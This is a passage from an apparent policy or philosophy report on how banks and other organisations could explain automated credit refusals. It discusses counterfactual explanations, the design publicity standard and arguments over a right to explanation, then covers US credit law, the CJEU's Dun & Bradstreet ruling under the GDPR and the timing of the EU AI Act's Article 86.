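The bank could give a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would have reversed the outcome. If the applicant had missed one payment instead of two, the model would have put her chance of default at 14 per cent, and she would have got the loan. If she had missed both payments but stayed at her old address, the figure would have been 5 per cent. Both statements are true, and the bank could send her either.

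Or it could explain what it built the model to achieve and how well the model does so. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it counts a borrower as a defaulter after 90 days without payment. Suppose that a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. If *p* is the chance of default, lending is profitable on average only when

1 − *p* > 4*p*

which means that *p* must be below 20 per cent. In the bank's tests, about 35 in every 100 borrowers with estimates like hers defaulted.

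Different people need different explanations. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define something as transparent to certain people if they can get relevant information about it, understand that information, and find it sufficient for what they want to do. Complete knowledge of an algorithm may be more than they need, and may still leave out what matters about the organisation using it.

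| Explanation | The applicant can | An auditor can | A court can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed reason | Dispute the missed payments, or explain them | Predict other decisions from it and count the failures | Ask whether the reason is lawful, once someone has shown that it was the real one |
| Counterfactual | Correct a false record, or apply again when her circumstances change | Make the same change to thousands of files | See whether a forbidden factor made the difference |
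| Purpose and performance | Judge whether the policy is reasonable | Check the published error rates and compare groups | Ask whether the policy serves a lawful aim at an acceptable cost |

The bank's choice of counterfactual matters to the applicant. Suppose a clerk recorded the move by mistake. A letter saying she had missed one payment too many would be accurate, but it would give her no reason to check the address on file, where the error is.

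Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, adds that whoever picks the counterfactual gains power over the person who receives it. Existing methods usually produce only a few, and the person can follow or ignore the advice but can't examine the reasons behind it. If the bank tells the woman that she would qualify had she not moved, she might turn down a job in another town to qualify next year. Pamuk, who is mainly concerned with governments, imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents what they must change to keep their child, from keeping appointments to moving home. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. A bank has less power, but the objection also applies to it when the loan is for a home.

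### Why a counterfactual doesn't justify a decision

Loi and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can help people get a better result next time, but deny that they can show a decision was justified. A counterfactual assumes that the organisation was right to judge people by the feature it mentions. The woman can learn that the bank refused her the loan because she had moved, without learning why a bank should count a move against anyone.

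They also argue that the morally important properties of these systems appear only over many decisions. Suppose that 12 in every 100 applicants from one ethnic group have missed two payments and moved house, compared with 6 in every 100 from another, and that the model refuses all of these applicants and no others. The bank then refuses the first group twice as often as the second. But if the model doesn't receive applicants' ethnicity, no counterfactual will mention it, because changing an applicant's ethnicity wouldn't change the decision.

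An auditor could find that gap by running enough files through the model, so the second argument applies to the single counterfactual an applicant receives, not to the method in general. The first argument is harder to answer, because even a complete list of the model's decisions in every possible case would only describe what it does. Justifying those decisions requires a reason why the bank may treat people that way.

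A counterfactual is more useful for casting doubt on a decision. If a woman learns that the bank would have lent to a man with exactly the same record, she knows to ask why her sex mattered, and the bank should explain. It may have an answer, for instance that the model uses sex to make its errors fairer.

### Design publicity, step by step

Loi and colleagues propose a four-part standard called design publicity, under which organisations publish what people need to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. It is meant more for society, or a regulator acting on society's behalf, than for the individual applicant.

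The organisation begins by stating its goal and any limits on how it may pursue that goal. Loi and colleagues call this value transparency, and they allow profit as a goal in a market economy. The bank might add that it wants its mistakes to fall equally on different groups. Loi and colleagues think the people who built the system and the people who use it should have the same goal, since otherwise nobody in charge has the reasons that shaped the system.

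Translation transparency concerns how the organisation turned that goal into something measurable. The paper's main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The seller might train the system to make as many correct classifications as possible, which gives admitting a terrorist the same weight as turning away a fan. Security experts could object as soon as they read this, and they would have a strong case, because if one visitor in 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody is right 99.998 per cent of the time. The bank's equivalent choices are the 90-day rule and the 20 per cent limit.

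The organisation then provides performance transparency by reporting how well the system meets the measured goal, how it tested the system and where the test data came from. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a model that works in one country's hospitals may fail in another's.

Finally, consistency transparency requires evidence that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone. Loi and colleagues cite work by Joshua Kroll and co-authors to argue that software can prove this even when nobody can read the rule. Developers often retrain models on new data, so an applicant the bank refuses on Friday might have succeeded on Monday. Loi and colleagues think the organisation should at least announce such changes when the stakes are high, and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance.

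Together these parts make a design explanation that cites the model's purpose and is supported by evidence about results. They also give an intentional explanation of the bank, though not of the model, because the published goal is the reason people at the bank chose to use the model. Both explanations are possible even if the model is opaque, because people can say what it is for and count its errors without reading its weights.

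Pamuk's criticism of technical transparency suggests a limit to design publicity. She argues that detailed disclosures mostly empower experts from private companies, who interpret them for everyone else. Few loan applicants could dispute a bank's measure of fairness. Her proposal, system-level justification, explains the whole system, as design publicity does, but it appeals to standards that citizens have set politically. Design publicity lets the bank choose its own measure as long as it declares the choice and exposes it to criticism.

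### Someone the model got wrong

About 65 of every 100 applicants with estimates like the woman's would have repaid. The bank refuses all 100 because it can't tell which ones would repay, and the 35 defaults would cost it as much as 140 good loans earn.

Loi and colleagues hold that these refusals can still be justified. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that if a society's institutions are just and officials administer them impartially, any resulting distribution of goods is also just. Similarly, they think that if the bank has justified the model's design and applies the model consistently, each of its decisions is justified, including those based on wrong predictions.

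Suppose the woman is one of the 65 and asks for an exception. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allots scarce treatment by lottery, until an official recognises the head physician's son and gives him a place without a draw. That exception is arbitrary, so it fails to respect the other patients equally. Yet if the hospital made an exception for everyone who wanted one, the lottery could no longer ration the treatment. The same reasoning works against the woman if she can say only that she will repay, because the 35 future defaulters could say that too.

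It works less well if she has evidence that the bank's information is wrong or incomplete. The bank may have confused her account with somebody else's and recorded missed payments that weren't hers. It would then have applied its rule consistently to false information, and nothing it published about the model would help her find out. Or she may have a new job that the model can't take into account. The bank can let a person review her case and still be consistent if it offers a review to everyone it refuses and changes decisions only on evidence, just as courts can hear appeals and remain impartial.

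The design itself may also be at fault. Suppose that 20 of the 35 defaults among people like her happened because the bank sent reminders to old addresses. If the bank now sends reminders by email, only 15 in 100 would default, which is below its limit, so it ought to lend to them. Its published figures would not show this if the test loans came from the same years as the training loans. But someone who read how the bank measured default might suspect it and could ask for a test on borrowers who had received their reminders. Design publicity would then let outsiders challenge the policy that led to the refusal, as Loi and colleagues want, but only if the bank discloses enough about its records.

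The bank also can't count how often it wrongly refuses people, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. It could learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. That need not count as inconsistent treatment, since Loi and colleagues regard even a lottery as consistent if everyone goes through it on the same terms.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

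Even if these explanations are useful, the woman may not have a right to any of them. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have such a right because they need it to protect their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to make one's case to decision makers and adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Opacity threatens this interest, especially in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. Vredenburgh concludes that these institutions owe people rule-based causal and normative explanations, and that the drawbacks of providing them are tolerable.

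A causal explanation of the refused loan would cover which facts about the woman led to the decision under the bank's rule, and a normative explanation would cover why the rule is appropriate. Counterfactuals provide part of the causal explanation, and design publicity provides much of the normative one. A bank might reply that nobody has to borrow from it, but this is a poor reply if every lender buys scores from the same company.

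Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, replies that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something that may be impossible to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. The difficulty of extracting explanations is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a network's inner features mean, but a much smaller one for counterfactuals, which need only a few more runs of the model. Outcomes also can't replace explanations entirely, because a regulator that found the bank's overall error rate acceptable would not have noticed that the bank had mixed up two customers' accounts.

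Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) attack the right to an explanation more broadly in *No right to an explanation*. They distinguish several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of one decision and of a whole system, and argue that the most plausible versions are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want. They concede that people could sometimes detect an unjustified decision only with an explanation, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

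The mixed-up account tests that concession. The bank could avoid some such errors by checking its records more often, which would also help people who never ask for an explanation. But it can't tell in advance whose file is wrong, while each applicant knows whether she missed a payment. An explanation gives her a chance to correct the error. If the bank can produce one automatically for almost nothing, the rarity of such errors is a weak reason to withhold it, though perhaps a stronger reason not to call it a *right*. Karlan and Kugelberg's case is much stronger against a demand for a full account of the model's inner workings, because that account would be expensive and few applicants could use it.

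### Three claims in the double standard

Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in other areas of policy. Their objection returns to the disagreement between Zerilli and colleagues, who reject a double standard of transparency, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, who defend one. People on both sides can mean any of three claims by "double standard": that algorithms *can* be explained more fully than people, that they *should* be, or that people should have less to explain.

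How fully an algorithm can be explained depends on the kind of explanation. A bank can easily test its model on altered files, state the model's purpose and measure its errors, but it may not be able to say what the model's inner features mean. Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Hayes and colleagues distinguish opacity caused by secrecy or by the audience's lack of technical skill from opacity caused by the system's complexity. An organisation can end its own secrecy whenever it likes, so secrecy is not evidence that an algorithm is hard to explain.

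Being able to explain something doesn't create a duty to explain it. A shop wrongs nobody by not publishing the error rates of the software that recommends its socks. Pamuk gives better reasons for asking more of algorithms when the stakes are high. Automation can remove the official a person might have argued with. The software's advice is also less likely than a human official's to make sense to people as a way of getting what they want. And when people follow that advice, they make the software's predictions more accurate, which makes the software harder to reform. These reasons support giving people counterfactuals, someone to appeal to and evidence about the software's performance. They don't show that every applicant should receive an account of the model's architecture, and Zerilli and colleagues worry that some regulatory proposals set a higher bar than is helpful.

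Neither claim implies that human decision-makers should have less to explain. The woman has the same interest in contesting a refusal whether a model or a loan officer made it. An officer can't state his own error rate, but the bank could work it out from his past decisions. If it does this for its model but not its staff, the difference is hard to defend except on grounds of cost.

Judging by these arguments, the duty to explain should be the same for people and algorithms. Whoever decides should give the affected person enough to contest the decision, and give the public enough to judge the policy. People and algorithms need different disclosures to meet that duty, because some evidence that is easy to get from a model is almost impossible to get from a person. So although Zerilli and colleagues are right about the duty, Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that fulfilling it will often mean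 disclosing more about an algorithm than about a person.

### What lenders have to say by law

Credit law in the United States has long required lenders to explain refusals, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation under the Act requires the principal reasons, and it isn't enough for a lender to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against her.

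Such notices name only the inputs that lowered a score most, though they look like the reasons a person would give. In this report's terms, they are very short design explanations that cite the mechanism. If a notice listed missed payments and length of residence, the woman would know that both mattered, which is more than the loan officer told her. She still wouldn't know that either one alone would have been harmless.

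European law goes further when a decision is fully automated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit. When she asked for more, Dun & Bradstreet claimed the rest was a trade secret.

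The judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced that result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the decision. A complicated system doesn't excuse it. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The judges told the Vienna court that it could accept a counterfactual, a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

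This is again a design explanation that cites the mechanism, but it is short enough for the applicant to use. The ruling supports Zerilli and colleagues' view that people need something simpler than a system's inner workings. It also requires the company to give the principles it really applied, so a letter that mentioned only the missed payments would probably not be enough. The judges didn't ask for the model's purpose or its error rates, so the right falls well short of design publicity. The right is meant to let one person contest one decision, and Loi and colleagues' criticism of counterfactuals matters less for that purpose. In many such cases the GDPR also lets the applicant obtain human intervention, which gives her the kind of review that a consistent procedure can include.

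The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the same court had partly closed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

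The EU's AI Act was meant to close more of the gap. When an organisation uses a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* says this covers decisions that a human helped to make. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the Act counts systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A bank would therefore have to give a design explanation of the model's part in the refusal and say what the bank itself had decided, which would make it harder to claim that the system made the whole decision.

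It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify and regulate stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, until 2 December 2027. The amendments didn't change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date stayed the same. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A court could hold that the Act's list of uses is enough to identify these systems in the meantime, or that the right has no effect until the postponed rules begin.

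A bank with an old model may be able to wait even longer. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that companies can keep selling copies of the same model. If the exemption extends to Article 86, a private bank that does not significantly change its model's design might never owe the woman an explanation under the AI Act. For now, an applicant in the EU can rely more safely on the GDPR.
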